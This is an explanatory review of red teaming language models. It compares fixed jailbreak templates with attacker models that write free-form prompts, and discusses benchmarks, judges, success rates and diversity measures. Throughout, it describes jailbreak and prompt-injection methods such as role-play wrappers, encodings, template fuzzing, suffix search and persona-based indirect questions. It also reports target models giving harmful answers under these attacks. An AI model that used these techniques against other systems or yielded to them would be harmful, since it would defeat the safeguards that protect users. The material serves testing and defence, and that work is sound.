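# Free-form and template-based red teaming of language models: success rates, diversity and the measurement of novelty

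## What template and free-form attack prompts are

Red teaming a language model means sending it prompts meant to make it misbehave. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and red teamers test whether the refusals hold when someone tries to get around them. They can use a template, which is a fixed text with a slot for any request. For a free-form attack, they can have a second language model, the attacker model, write whole prompts against the target model, the one being tested. Researchers disagree about which approach finds more weaknesses, and much of the disagreement is about what to count and how.

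Developers attack their own models because plain requests reveal only some of the unsafe behavior. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on 264 hazardous requests, first unaltered and then reworked with known attacks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. A developer who finds such a weakness before release can still fix it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) adds that weaknesses an automated search can find with few resources are usually also easy to patch, so developers have little excuse for leaving them in.

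Sometimes red teaming only needs to show that a weakness exists, and one successful prompt is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this an existence proof. But a claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is better than another, requires a success rate, which is subject to all the difficulties of measurement.

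### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its training taught it to refuse. If a developer trains a model never to name the colour purple, a user who gets it to say the word has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions the model should have followed. Suppose a paint shop uses a model without that training as a sales assistant and tells it not to mention purple. If the assistant reads a web page where a stranger has planted an order to name the colour, and obeys it, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection.

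Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of research on prompt injection, define a jailbreak by its target, safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding trusted instructions. On their account, the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A customer who types the overriding order into the shop's chat window also commits an injection, although the same sentence sent to the specially trained model would be a jailbreak. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) instead treats jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the two as successive steps of one attack, in which injection delivers the attacker's instructions to the model and jailbreaking then frees the model from its constraints.

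Attack collections differ in what they include, so an attack that looks new compared with one collection may be common in another. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 attack instructions from public datasets but left out jailbreak benchmarks, because those contain no trusted instruction to override. The MLCommons methodology instead excludes instructions that arrive through documents or tool outputs.

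The purple rule has a published precedent. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) defined an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", so that violations would be indisputable. They trained three small open models to avoid the word. With the better of their two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question. The researchers then used their full access to the models' internals to search for strings of characters to add to the end of the questions. With those strings added, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The models are now outdated, but the experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on ordinary questions and still fail almost every time under attack.

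### Goal, strategy and wording

An attack prompt has three parts that can vary separately. The goal is the forbidden output or action the tester wants, here the word "purple". The strategy is how the prompt is meant to obtain it. A tester might ask the model to play a painter describing a canvas, or claim to need the word for an eye test. The wording is everything else, so replacing the painter with a weaver changes only the wording. If "orange" were also forbidden, asking the painter for that word instead would change only the goal.

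An attack's goal and its strategy are independent, or nearly so. The methodology paper by Maple and colleagues classifies them separately because a strategy can serve many harmful goals, each of which can be pursued with many strategies. Timm and colleagues use a similar division. Their test kit has 67 building blocks, from role-play framings to text encodings, with more than 10⁸ valid combinations, each a distinct attack.

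There are even more possible wordings. For a prompt of 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and a vocabulary of 100,000, Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible texts at about 10²⁵⁰. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but so many wordings remain that a large number of distinct prompts is weak evidence that a method has found many ways of attacking. The prompts may all be rewordings of one attack.

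Counting strategies instead would be natural, but there is no agreed way to count them. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by the feature of the prompt they rely on: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation set up, or the form required of the answer. A prompt can belong to several classes, and only 38.3% of the 4,663 benchmark templates they labelled fell into just one. The MLCommons scheme assigns each attack to one category, based on its dominant mechanism. A prompt that tells the model to play a painter and to give the colour one letter per line therefore uses two strategies under the first scheme but one under the second.

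### Four degrees of freedom

Methods differ in how much of the prompt they set in advance. A fixed template sets everything except the request. For example, a tester might write a scene set in a studio and leave a gap for the request, filling it with "Name the colour of this robe" in one test and a different request in the next. Because the rest of the wording stays the same, the test is easy to repeat on another model.

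Rewriting methods alter an existing prompt, called a seed. An attacker model might turn the studio into a dye works and the painter into an apprentice with a question. A program can also alter the seed without a language model, by swapping sentences or adding characters. After one round the result is clearly a version of the studio scene, but after fifty it may not be, and someone has to decide whether it is still the same attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, "seed" means the bare hazardous request, while other methods start from a complete attack that already worked.

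A tester can also give the attacker model only a strategy and let it choose the wording. If told to use role play, for example, the model might write a radio interview with a bishop about his vestments, or a bedtime story. Human testers also work this way. Timm and colleagues mostly took the mechanism of a public attack and wrote their own version, because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation.

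In free-form generation, the attacker model writes the whole prompt without a template or seed. The only instruction may be to make the target say "purple", or to make it break some rule. The resulting prompt may well be a straightforward question about mixing red and blue paint, to which the forbidden word is the natural answer. The attacker model can still be given material to work from. In the free-form method *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025), it receives a description of a person and writes from that person's point of view.

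These degrees have no sharp boundaries between them, and they don't indicate whether a method learns from the target's answers. Timm and colleagues call a method dynamic if it repeatedly queries the target and adapts to the answers, and static otherwise. A free-form writer could be either, but an attacker model that rewrites a seed once without seeing any answer is static.

Papers also categorize attacks differently. Diao and colleagues group the search for suffixes (strings added to the end of a request, as in the purple experiment) with the mutation of templates, because both transform a seed. Their own method belongs to the other category. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that search over individual tokens from attacks built at the level of meaning, which puts suffix search in the first group and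 both handwritten and model-written prompts in the second. A reader who sees "template-based" or "prompt-level" in an abstract has to check which attacks the paper includes under that term.

Some definitions have no obvious place for free-form attacks. *SoK* (2026), a separate systematization, on robustness against jailbreaks, defines a jailbreak prompt as a transformation T of a harmful request that the model would normally refuse:

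P_jailbreak = T(P_harmful)

For a template attack, success means that the answer fulfils the original request, P_harmful. A prompt written from scratch may have no original request, so Diao and colleagues instead judge whether the answer to the prompt is harmful. The two tests can give different results, since a model may say something harmful that nobody asked for.

### Judges, success rates and distances

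The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, can be a person, a rule, or another language model. For the purple model, a rule that searches the answer for the string "purple" is enough. This rule counts "I'm afraid I can't discuss purple" as a success for the attacker, but not "the colour of a ripe aubergine". In a similar example from Chouldechova and colleagues, misbehaviour is defined as any answer containing "hibiscus", which is perfectly precise but useless as a measure of safety. Real judges work with definitions that matter for safety but that nobody can apply exactly.

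The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. These two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose there are ten banned colours, each a separate goal, with twenty prompts for each. If one prompt per colour works, the ASR is 5% by attacks (10 of 200) and 100% by goals (10 of 10). Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published rates are generally shares of goals, despite the name. Diao and colleagues count prompts, which is the natural choice for a method without a fixed list of goals.

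To compare texts, researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two such lists, a and b:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and near 1 when they are unrelated. The embedding model determines what the distance captures, and Damianakis and Psounis warn that ordinary models place texts by topic and content, which may not match how an attack works. The studio scene may sit close to the plain question about mixing paint, because both concern paint, but far from the interview with the bishop, which uses the same strategy.

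### Diverse is not the same as new

Diversity is how much the attacks in a set differ from each other, while novelty is how much an attack differs from a stated reference set of known attacks.

Suppose a tester copies twelve purple attacks from a public list, each with a different strategy. The set is diverse, but none of it is new relative to that list. A second tester discovers that any request for the weather on an invented planet makes the target name the colour. This trick isn't on the list, and the tester has an attacker model write five hundred versions of it. They are all new relative to the list, but the set has hardly any diversity. If the list's owner then adds the planet trick, the five hundred prompts are no longer new, but their diversity score stays the same because the prompts haven't changed.

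Published scores can differ in a similar way. Diao and colleagues measured prompts from GPTFuzzer, a method that mutates human-written jailbreak templates. The prompts' average embedding distance was 0.91 from the original requests and 0.65 from each other. The higher figure does not measure novelty, because it compares the prompts with the original requests rather than with known attacks. Wrapping a short question in a long text can move its embedding a long way, even if the text is a well-known template. A set of prompts could therefore score 0.91 without containing a new strategy.

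People who favour known templates want tests that anyone can repeat and apply equally to every model. Advocates of free-form generation reply that prompts made from seeds stay close to those seeds and miss weaknesses elsewhere. A third group starts from seeds or named strategies and searches more widely, hoping to combine some repeatability with broader coverage. The groups disagree about whether their success rates are comparable, what diversity scores measure, and how much a prompt must differ from an existing one to count as a new attack rather than a paraphrase. They also disagree about whether training an attacker model for success causes narrowing, a loss of diversity in its prompts.

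## The case for testing with known attack templates

Suppose a developer reports that attacks succeed half as often against this year's model as against last year's. If the testers wrote new attacks each year, the model may have become safer, or this year's attacks may simply have been worse. Running the same attacks on both models rules out the second explanation. This is the main argument for testing with a fixed set of known attacks, and Maple and colleagues make it in their methodology paper for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

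Supporters of this view also point out that a hospital or bank that deploys a model may have to explain to a regulator what it tested and why. MLCommons (2026) announced the methodology as a remedy for ad hoc testing, which is hard to defend to a regulator. If testers classify their attacks, an auditor can see which kinds they included and which they left out. Maple and colleagues warn that famous role-play templates dominate informal collections, while less visible techniques, such as encodings, are scarce. A model that does well on such a collection may only be good at resisting role play, so they care more about covering distinct kinds of attack than about the number of prompts.

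Templates also take little effort to use, because any question fits into any template. A tester with 100 templates and 100 questions can combine them into 10,000 prompts. *TurboFuzzLLM*, a 2025 paper by practitioners who needed attack prompts in large numbers, gives this as a reason for building on a template method.

### How template methods produce prompts

Template methods include handwritten wrappers, such as the studio scene, and encodings, which change a request's form but not its meaning, for example by writing it in a cipher. In 2023 and 2024, researchers increasingly automated the writing of such prompts, and some used programs to generate new templates from old ones.

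*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests language models by altering known attack templates. It borrows the idea from fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs. The researchers collected human-written templates from the internet and kept those into which any question could be inserted. Their program picks a template from this pool, alters it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. If a judge model counts the answer as a success, the program adds the altered template to the pool; otherwise it discards the template.

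The program needs a rule for picking the next template. One rule that Yu and colleagues tried gives each template a score:

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the weight given to rarely picked templates. With N = 100 and c = 0.5, a template with an average reward of 0.6 after 50 picks scores about 0.81, while one with an average of 0.3 after two picks scores about 1.18, so the program tries the second. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that an early success could lead the program to keep favouring one template and its descendants, reducing diversity. They designed a tree search to counteract this.

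They reported attack success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when they started from templates that had failed. Those results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. A smaller finding in the same paper is more relevant today. One template worked on an early version of the model behind ChatGPT but failed on an updated version. When the researchers added text at the beginning, it worked on both. A tester with only the original template would have concluded that the update had fixed the problem.

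The example counts against testing each attack with a single fixed text. The MLCommons methodology therefore calls for several variants of an attack when one would not capture its range. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) keeps GPTFuzzer's general approach but makes the search more efficient, because it finds that pairing every new template with every question wastes a good deal of effort.

### What goes into a fixed suite

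By 2024, researchers had begun to build shared benchmarks. HarmBench provided a common framework for comparing automated attack methods and models' refusals, with specially trained classifiers as judges. JailbreakBench set a fixed list of forbidden behaviours and required contributors to publish their attack prompts. Maple and colleagues, in their paper on the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, object that existing benchmarks share no scheme for stating which attacks they cover, so nobody can compare their coverage.

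Their own scheme divides attacks into four families, then eight categories, then seventeen leaves, each a single mechanism. For v1.0 they implemented twelve attacks, at least one from each category, all drawn from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A problem with the judge made them exclude one attack from the analysis, so the category of content framing and deception has no result. Each attack counts under only one leaf, so the twelve attacks can cover at most twelve of the seventeen leaves. That coverage isn't impressive, but the classification lets readers work it out.

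In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns research papers into working attack code. One language model plans the implementation, another writes it, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system produced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, and all of them run in the same test software. For 22 of the attacks, it could also consult the original researchers' code. Fang and colleagues chose only papers with results on JailbreakBench or AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. This made the results easier to check, but the 30 attacks aren't a sample of all known attacks.

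The AI Security Leaderboard, from the research organisation FAR.AI, builds its attacks from 67 smaller pieces, which Timm and colleagues call primitives: 23 core strategies that carry the request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. A combination of primitives is called a composite. The researchers drew 1,000 composites at random and had an experienced red teamer put together another 500. Both sets spread their attacks roughly evenly over the core strategies so that no single strategy could dominate.

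### Comparing models under the same attacks

MLCommons sums up its comparison of plain and attacked requests in the Resilience Gap, the difference between the two shares of safe answers:

Resilience Gap = safe share without attack − safe share under attack

The average gap across the eight models was 7.57 percentage points, but it was about 21 points for the three smaller models and negative for three of the five larger ones. Good behaviour on plain requests did not guarantee resistance to attacks. Requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers 1.56% of the time before the attacks and 16.67% of the time under them. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, in 35.7% of answers, followed by wrappers and schemas, which ask for the answer in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to override the rules and small changes to the text each succeeded in between 12.0%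 and 14.9% of answers.

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, and measured the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked very strong on average, with a success rate of 9.13%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. Yet one attack succeeded on 82% of requests. MLCommons also found GPT-OSS-120B fairly resistant, with a gap of 3.3 points, but an average cannot show that a single attack is highly successful. On GPT-5.1, the rates ranged from 0% to 94%. Attacks that put the request in a formal format, such as code or a specification, were the most successful type overall, with a mean of 66.0%, but their rate on GPT-OSS-120B was only 2.1%. These results are good evidence for testing every model with the same broad set of attacks, since a tester with three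 or four attacks could have reached almost any conclusion about GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5.1.

On the leaderboard, an attack counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful goals in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found that 63 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Finding a universal attack by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found no universal attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

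The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be an artefact of the method. But the test cannot rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a score of zero does not rule out successful attacks. If the random attacks are representative, no successes in 1,000 tries is still compatible with a success share of about 0.3%, which could mean some 300,000 universal attacks among the kit's 10⁸ or more combinations.

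All three suites also depend on their judges. Timm and colleagues compared theirs with human labels and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so their counts are more likely to be too low than too high. On answers that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe share of at least 37.9%, and the benchmark's figure under attack was 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge on average, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the absolute figures as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, though they concede that its errors may differ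 from model to model.

### Comparing one year with the next

A fixed set of attacks is supposed to make results comparable over time, but this has so far been harder to achieve. MLCommons reported a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points for text models in v0.5 of its benchmark, released in 2025, against 7.57 points in v1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as a large improvement in safety, because they had changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge. For v1.1 they plan another new judge, a different source of requests and more attacks. They do keep the v1.0 attacks and settings on file, so they could run the old test on newer models alongside the new one. Unless they do, results from different releases won't be comparable.

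In a small example from the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues ran the same kit on Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3. If the testers had used new attacks for each version, it would have been difficult to tell whether the biology safeguards had improved or the testers had missed something.

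A repeatable test also requires attacks that stay the same when someone else implements them. Fang and colleagues compared the success rates of their 30 reconstructions with the published ones and found an average difference of +0.26 percentage points. This average makes the system look more accurate than it is, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average size of 5.7 points. The researchers also ordered a second round of repairs only when a reconstruction fell more than ten points short, and didn't correct those that did too well, so the procedure could push the average up but not down.

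An attack's name and its description in a paper are evidently not enough to specify it. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared reconstructions made with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper's text alone and 86.3% with the code, while the original papers had reported 77.0%. Much of the difference came from details such as default settings and how often the program retries. MLCommons also failed to reproduce some published rates. Maple and colleagues attribute this partly to newer models and partly to different definitions of success.

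### Leaks and secrecy

Maple and colleagues argue in the v1.0 paper that training a model on a public test set, or optimising it for a public judge, raises scores without making the model more robust. This may have happened in their own results, where three models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. The models may have recognised the wrapper and refused whatever was inside. But they may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to decode the answers, and we can't tell which from the data. Maple and colleagues think that refusing anything in a known jailbreak format could be a useful defence with little inconvenience to ordinary users, and they may test for it separately in future. It would still be poor evidence of how a model handles an unfamiliar format.

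MLCommons withholds the prompts, templates, code and even the names of its attacks, citing the danger of leaks and the risk that criminals would use them. The protection is incomplete because the 264 underlying requests come from a public practice set, though MLCommons plans to switch to a hidden one. Timm and colleagues guard against leaks by rewriting public attacks, and they give their full report only to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers who ask for it. Fang and colleagues publish their code and acknowledge that it could help attackers.

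Secrecy makes outside checking difficult. One of the MLCommons attacks used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight under test, which may have made it look worse than it is. Maple and colleagues found and disclosed the overlap, but an outsider who didn't know what the attacks were could hardly have found it. Google DeepMind staff also helped write the paper, and two of the tested models are Google's, so independent checks would be valuable. MLCommons offers controlled access to auditors and trusted researchers. By the time of the v1.0 paper, one member organisation had reviewed the attack code under this arrangement.

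The consortium also withholds each model's results by type of attack. Users of v1.0 therefore can't find out which kinds of manipulation a given model resists, a shortcoming that the methodology paper criticized in earlier benchmarks. Maple and colleagues intend to publish these results once they can calculate margins of error, which they can't yet do because their judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Waiting is reasonable given the judge's error rates, but for now the taxonomy is more useful to MLCommons than to anyone choosing a model.

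### Attacks that nobody has published

Secrecy and better judges can't make up for attacks that are missing from the catalogue. MLCommons deliberately invents no new techniques, and v1.0 leaves out attacks that take several messages. The conference slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) count 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 in one curated collection, and describe how a frozen benchmark falls further behind with each new paper. Fang and colleagues respond by making new attacks faster to add. If adding one takes half an hour, the suite can keep up with the literature, though it will still lag behind an attacker who doesn't publish.

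Timm and colleagues can go somewhat further, since most of their combinations have probably never appeared in a paper and they developed a few of the primitives themselves. But combining known pieces may not reveal new kinds of weakness. For the two vulnerable models, the expert's attacks did best in almost exactly the same areas as random combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than finding different ones. Because of the cost, they also left out every method that adapts to the target's answers, although they expect such methods to do better against the most robust models. They therefore present their standard as a minimum, and a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the kit.

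## The case for free-form generation

Supporters of free-form generation doubt that altering known prompts reveals much that published attacks miss, because the altered prompts tend to stay close to the originals. A tester who takes a list of harmful requests and wraps each one in new text is still testing only those requests. An attacker model that writes the whole prompt may cause a failure that no tester had thought of.

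Diao and colleagues, who developed AutoRed, illustrate the argument with a two-dimensional plot of prompt embeddings. Prompts from three seed-based methods largely overlapped with their seeds, while AutoRed's prompts lay elsewhere. This overlap is expected, because seed-based methods of this kind keep the request and change only its presentation. GPTFuzzer is also seed-based, but its prompts lay far from the original requests. The plot is good evidence that a method tied to a list of goals won't discover new goals, but it doesn't establish whether such a method can discover new strategies.

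### Questions written by a language model

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Until then, testers had mostly written their questions or templates by hand. Perez and colleagues had Gopher itself write the questions, passed them to the chatbot, and used a smaller model to judge whether each reply was offensive. They prompted Gopher only with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, which it continued. It wrote half a million different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

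Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the opening questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset. The attacker model asked about embarrassing moments, or about what the chatbot would do if there were no consequences, and the chatbot sometimes answered with vulgarity or went along with a dubious premise. A developer who tested only with hostile questions could easily have missed these failures, which makes them the paper's best evidence for free-form generation.

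Perez and colleagues also tried to count what the human testers had missed. They listed the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to accompany offensiveness, and 37 of them never occurred in the human dataset. That figure is harder to interpret, because a chatbot can insult people in many different words and a missing phrase may belong to a kind of failure the testers had already found. The human dataset also had only 2,598 opening questions, and a larger one would have contained more phrases.

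Because the questions had no fixed goal, the researchers could use them again with a different judge. They searched the same half a million replies for runs of 13 words copied from Gopher's training data and found 1,709 cases. To look for private information, they changed the opening line so that the attacker model would generate requests for phone numbers. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some belonged to real people or helplines. They also ran whole conversations between the attacker model and the chatbot. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, which a suite of single prompts, such as MLCommons v1.0, would miss.

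Even this founding paper used templates for one purpose, to find out which groups of people the chatbot discussed offensively. The attacker model wrote 100,000 questions with a blank for the group, and 10,000 group names to fill the blank. Perez and colleagues wanted to vary only the group, just as other testers run identical attacks on different models so that only the model varies.

An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. More generally, OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

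These results come from a 2022 chatbot whose replies were kept inoffensive mainly by a written instruction, so innocent questions probably drew offensive replies more easily than they would from a current model. Even with a current model, though, a search without seeds can find only what its judge can detect, and Perez and colleagues concede that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) adds that a suitable classifier exists only if somebody has already defined the harm, whereas language models often fail in ways that nobody anticipated. The paper therefore proposes starting from the target model's outputs in its intended setting.

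### How AutoRed works

AutoRed, from 2025, applies free-form generation to models with safety training. It starts from personas, which are descriptions of people, taken from a public collection that language models compiled from web text. The attacker model, Mistral Large 2, receives a persona and writes a one-line question in that role. It is instructed to lead another model towards harmful information without openly asking for it. The finished prompt is the persona, written in the first person, followed by the question.

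Testing every prompt on several models would be expensive, so Diao and colleagues first sent 50,000 prompts to six small open models. A judge model checked the answers, and each prompt received a score:

R = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(6)

Here S(i) is 1 if the i-th model gave a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers then trained another small model, the verifier, to predict this score from the prompt alone, so AutoRed could generate and sort large numbers of prompts without querying the target models. The attacker model rewrote prompts with low predicted scores, and the verifier scored the new versions.

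The AutoRed-Hard set contains 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6, meaning that the verifier predicted all six small models would fail. AutoRed-Medium contains 6,342 prompts with a predicted score of 5. The predictions were only moderately accurate, since in a test 68% of the prompts rated above 3 actually scored above 3. The selection was still useful, because the Hard prompts drew harmful answers from eight larger models from 2024 at rates between 44% and 84%.

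Of 100,000 prompts written with personas, 373 scored 5 or 6, meaning they should work on nearly every model, compared with 26 of 100,000 written without personas. But personas also produced more prompts that scored below 1 and should work on no model. About 23,500 of the prompts without personas scored at least 1, twice as many as with personas.

Even with personas, more than 99% of the prompts in this experiment scored below the Medium threshold. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that producing Hard prompts is inefficient. The degree of inefficiency is uncertain, because in another of their experiments 1,944 of 50,000 prompts from the same attacker model scored 5 or 6, a yield about ten times as high.

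One round of rewriting by Mistral Large turned 618 of 50,000 failed prompts, those with a score of 0, into Medium or Hard prompts. On GPT-4o, the successful rewrites had an attack success rate of 61.5%, measured by prompts, compared with 6.0% for the originals. This overstates the effect of rewriting on a typical prompt, because the comparison includes only rewrites that the verifier had rated 5 or 6 and leaves out the nearly 99% that scored lower.

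The method also needs an attacker model with weak safeguards. With Llama 3 8B as the attacker, AutoRed produced no prompts scoring 5 or 6, but with Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, it produced 4,512. Diao and colleagues expect suitable attackers to become scarcer as models become safer. This constrains outsiders who depend on public models much more than a developer that can train its own attacker.

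### What AutoRed's prompts reveal

Without a list of forbidden requests, it is harder to tell whether a successful prompt has exposed a weakness. Diao and colleagues approached this by asking the larger models whether each prompt might lead to a risky answer. GPT-4o flagged 70.2% of the Hard prompts and gave harmful answers to 81.8% of the same set, so it must have done both for at least 52%. If the judge was right about the answers, GPT-4o failed on these prompts even though it could identify the risk when asked.

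DeepSeek's chat model flagged only 7.8% of the Hard prompts. Diao and colleagues infer that the risk was too well hidden for the model to detect, but many of the prompts may have been harmless, and a strict judge may have counted ordinary answers as failures. In one example from the Medium set, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics. Recommending honey may be poor veterinary advice, but it is much less dangerous than helping someone build a weapon.

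Three human experts checked a sample of 200 items, and the judge agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83 (the maximum is 1, and both false alarms and missed cases lower the score). This makes it unlikely that most of the verdicts were mistakes. However, the experts followed the judge's own guidelines, so we can't conclude from their agreement that the guidelines set a sensible threshold.

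### Whether personas are a kind of template

Each AutoRed prompt has its own persona and question, with hardly any fixed wording. The attacker model's instructions, however, are a template with a slot for the persona. They leave the goal and most of the wording open but prescribe much of the strategy, which is to ask indirectly, in one line, as somebody with a plausible reason for wanting to know. All 7,162 prompts share this form.

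Some evidence suggests that the shared form matters. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse 2,000 of the Medium prompts, and the success rate of the Hard prompts against it fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. They attribute this to the similar style of the two sets. Training on 2,000 examples probably wouldn't have protected the model so completely against 820 unrelated attacks. The researchers plan to leave the persona out at random in future tests, in case developers train their models to react to it.

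Personas also affect the choice of topics. Healthcare, construction and manufacturing account for more than half of the Hard set. The models may be weakest in these areas, or the concentration could come from the available personas and the attacker model's tendencies.

AutoRed isn't entirely free of seeds either, because its rewriting stage starts from an existing prompt, although AutoRed writes that prompt itself. Diao and colleagues also tried the Hard prompts as seeds for two older methods, AutoDAN and CodeChameleon. In their own figures, the success rate fell in all four comparisons, in one case from 68.7% to 41.1%, yet they write that using these seeds consistently improved it.

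### Testing from a written policy

Another way to avoid using a list of requests is to give the attacker model the rule that the target model must not break. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) at Meta Superintelligence Labs and Carnegie Mellon University propose this as a replacement for testing with fixed examples. They argue that no list can cover every risk, and that extending one takes too long when a company often changes its policies. Like Maple and colleagues, they also worry that a model may do well on fixed examples only because it has learned them.

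An example-based test of the purple model might use one prompt requesting the colour of a robe and another requesting the colour of an aubergine. A policy-based test would give the attacker model the rule against naming purple and count any prompt that led to a violation. Hu and colleagues used 14 policies from Llama Guard, Meta's judge model, covering categories such as violent crime, privacy and elections. They gave the attacker model, Google's Gemma 3, the name and description of one category at a time, and it wrote 20,000 prompts for each category without human advice about strategies.

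Each prompt went to the target model five times and counted as successful only if the judge found all five answers unsafe. Since there is no list of goals to tick off, Hu and colleagues measure coverage instead. For tests in one language, it comes to this:

coverage = policies with an attack success rate above 10% / all policies

The success rate here is the share of prompts that succeed, counted after removing near-duplicates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained attacker model covered 9 of the 14 policies, with an average success rate of 21.1%. After training on its own successful prompts, it covered 13, with an average of 56.2%.

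In one experiment, the researchers trained the attacker model only on the nine policies it had already covered. Its success rate also rose on the others, passing the 10% threshold on four of the remaining five. This supports the claim that a policy-based method can handle new rules without new examples. It also suggests that similar strategies work across quite different policies, so the attacker doesn't need a different kind of attack for each of the 13 policies.

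Coverage is a coarse measure. It ranged only from 9 to 11 policies across eight open models, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had the same score. It also depends as much on the attacker as on the target. Hu and colleagues point out that high coverage may mean that the model is unsafe or that the method is good. To compare models, they sensibly used the same generated prompts for all eight, but this turns free-form prompts into a fixed test, which can leak.

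A policy still relies on a list of categories. The 14 categories cover far more failures than a list of examples could, but a harmful answer outside them doesn't count, and the judge has to apply each description correctly. The objection in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* therefore still has some force, because someone has to anticipate the categories of failure, though not the individual examples.

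The attacker model's instructions, like AutoRed's, are a template, here with a slot for the policy. Hu and colleagues tested how much the wording of such instructions matters, using a version with a slot for a listed request. When they substituted the instructions from PAIR, an older attack method that supplies human strategies, the share of listed goals achieved on Claude 3.5 barely changed, from 96.0% to 96.5%. When they kept their own instructions but replaced the attacker model, Gemma 3, with the older Vicuna 13B, the share fell to 30.5%. Success evidently depended much more on the attacker model than on its instructions. The experiment didn't measure whether the prompts became more or less varied.

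Claude 3.5 dates from 2024, and results on newer models were mixed. Each listed goal counted as achieved if any of 30 selected prompts worked. The method achieved 87.5% of the goals on GPT-OSS-120B, which had resisted most of the attacks rebuilt by Fang and colleagues. On GPT-5 it achieved at most 23%, and none at a medium level of reasoning. GPT-5 returned an error for most of the prompts, and Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked them. If so, the zero reflects the whole system and is little evidence about the model behind the filter.

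### GPT-Red and training by self-play

AutoRed and Jailbreak-Zero let the attacker model choose what to ask for. GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, is usually given a fixed goal and has to find a way to achieve it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained, mainly for prompt injection. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red extends this approach to many kinds of task and many target models.

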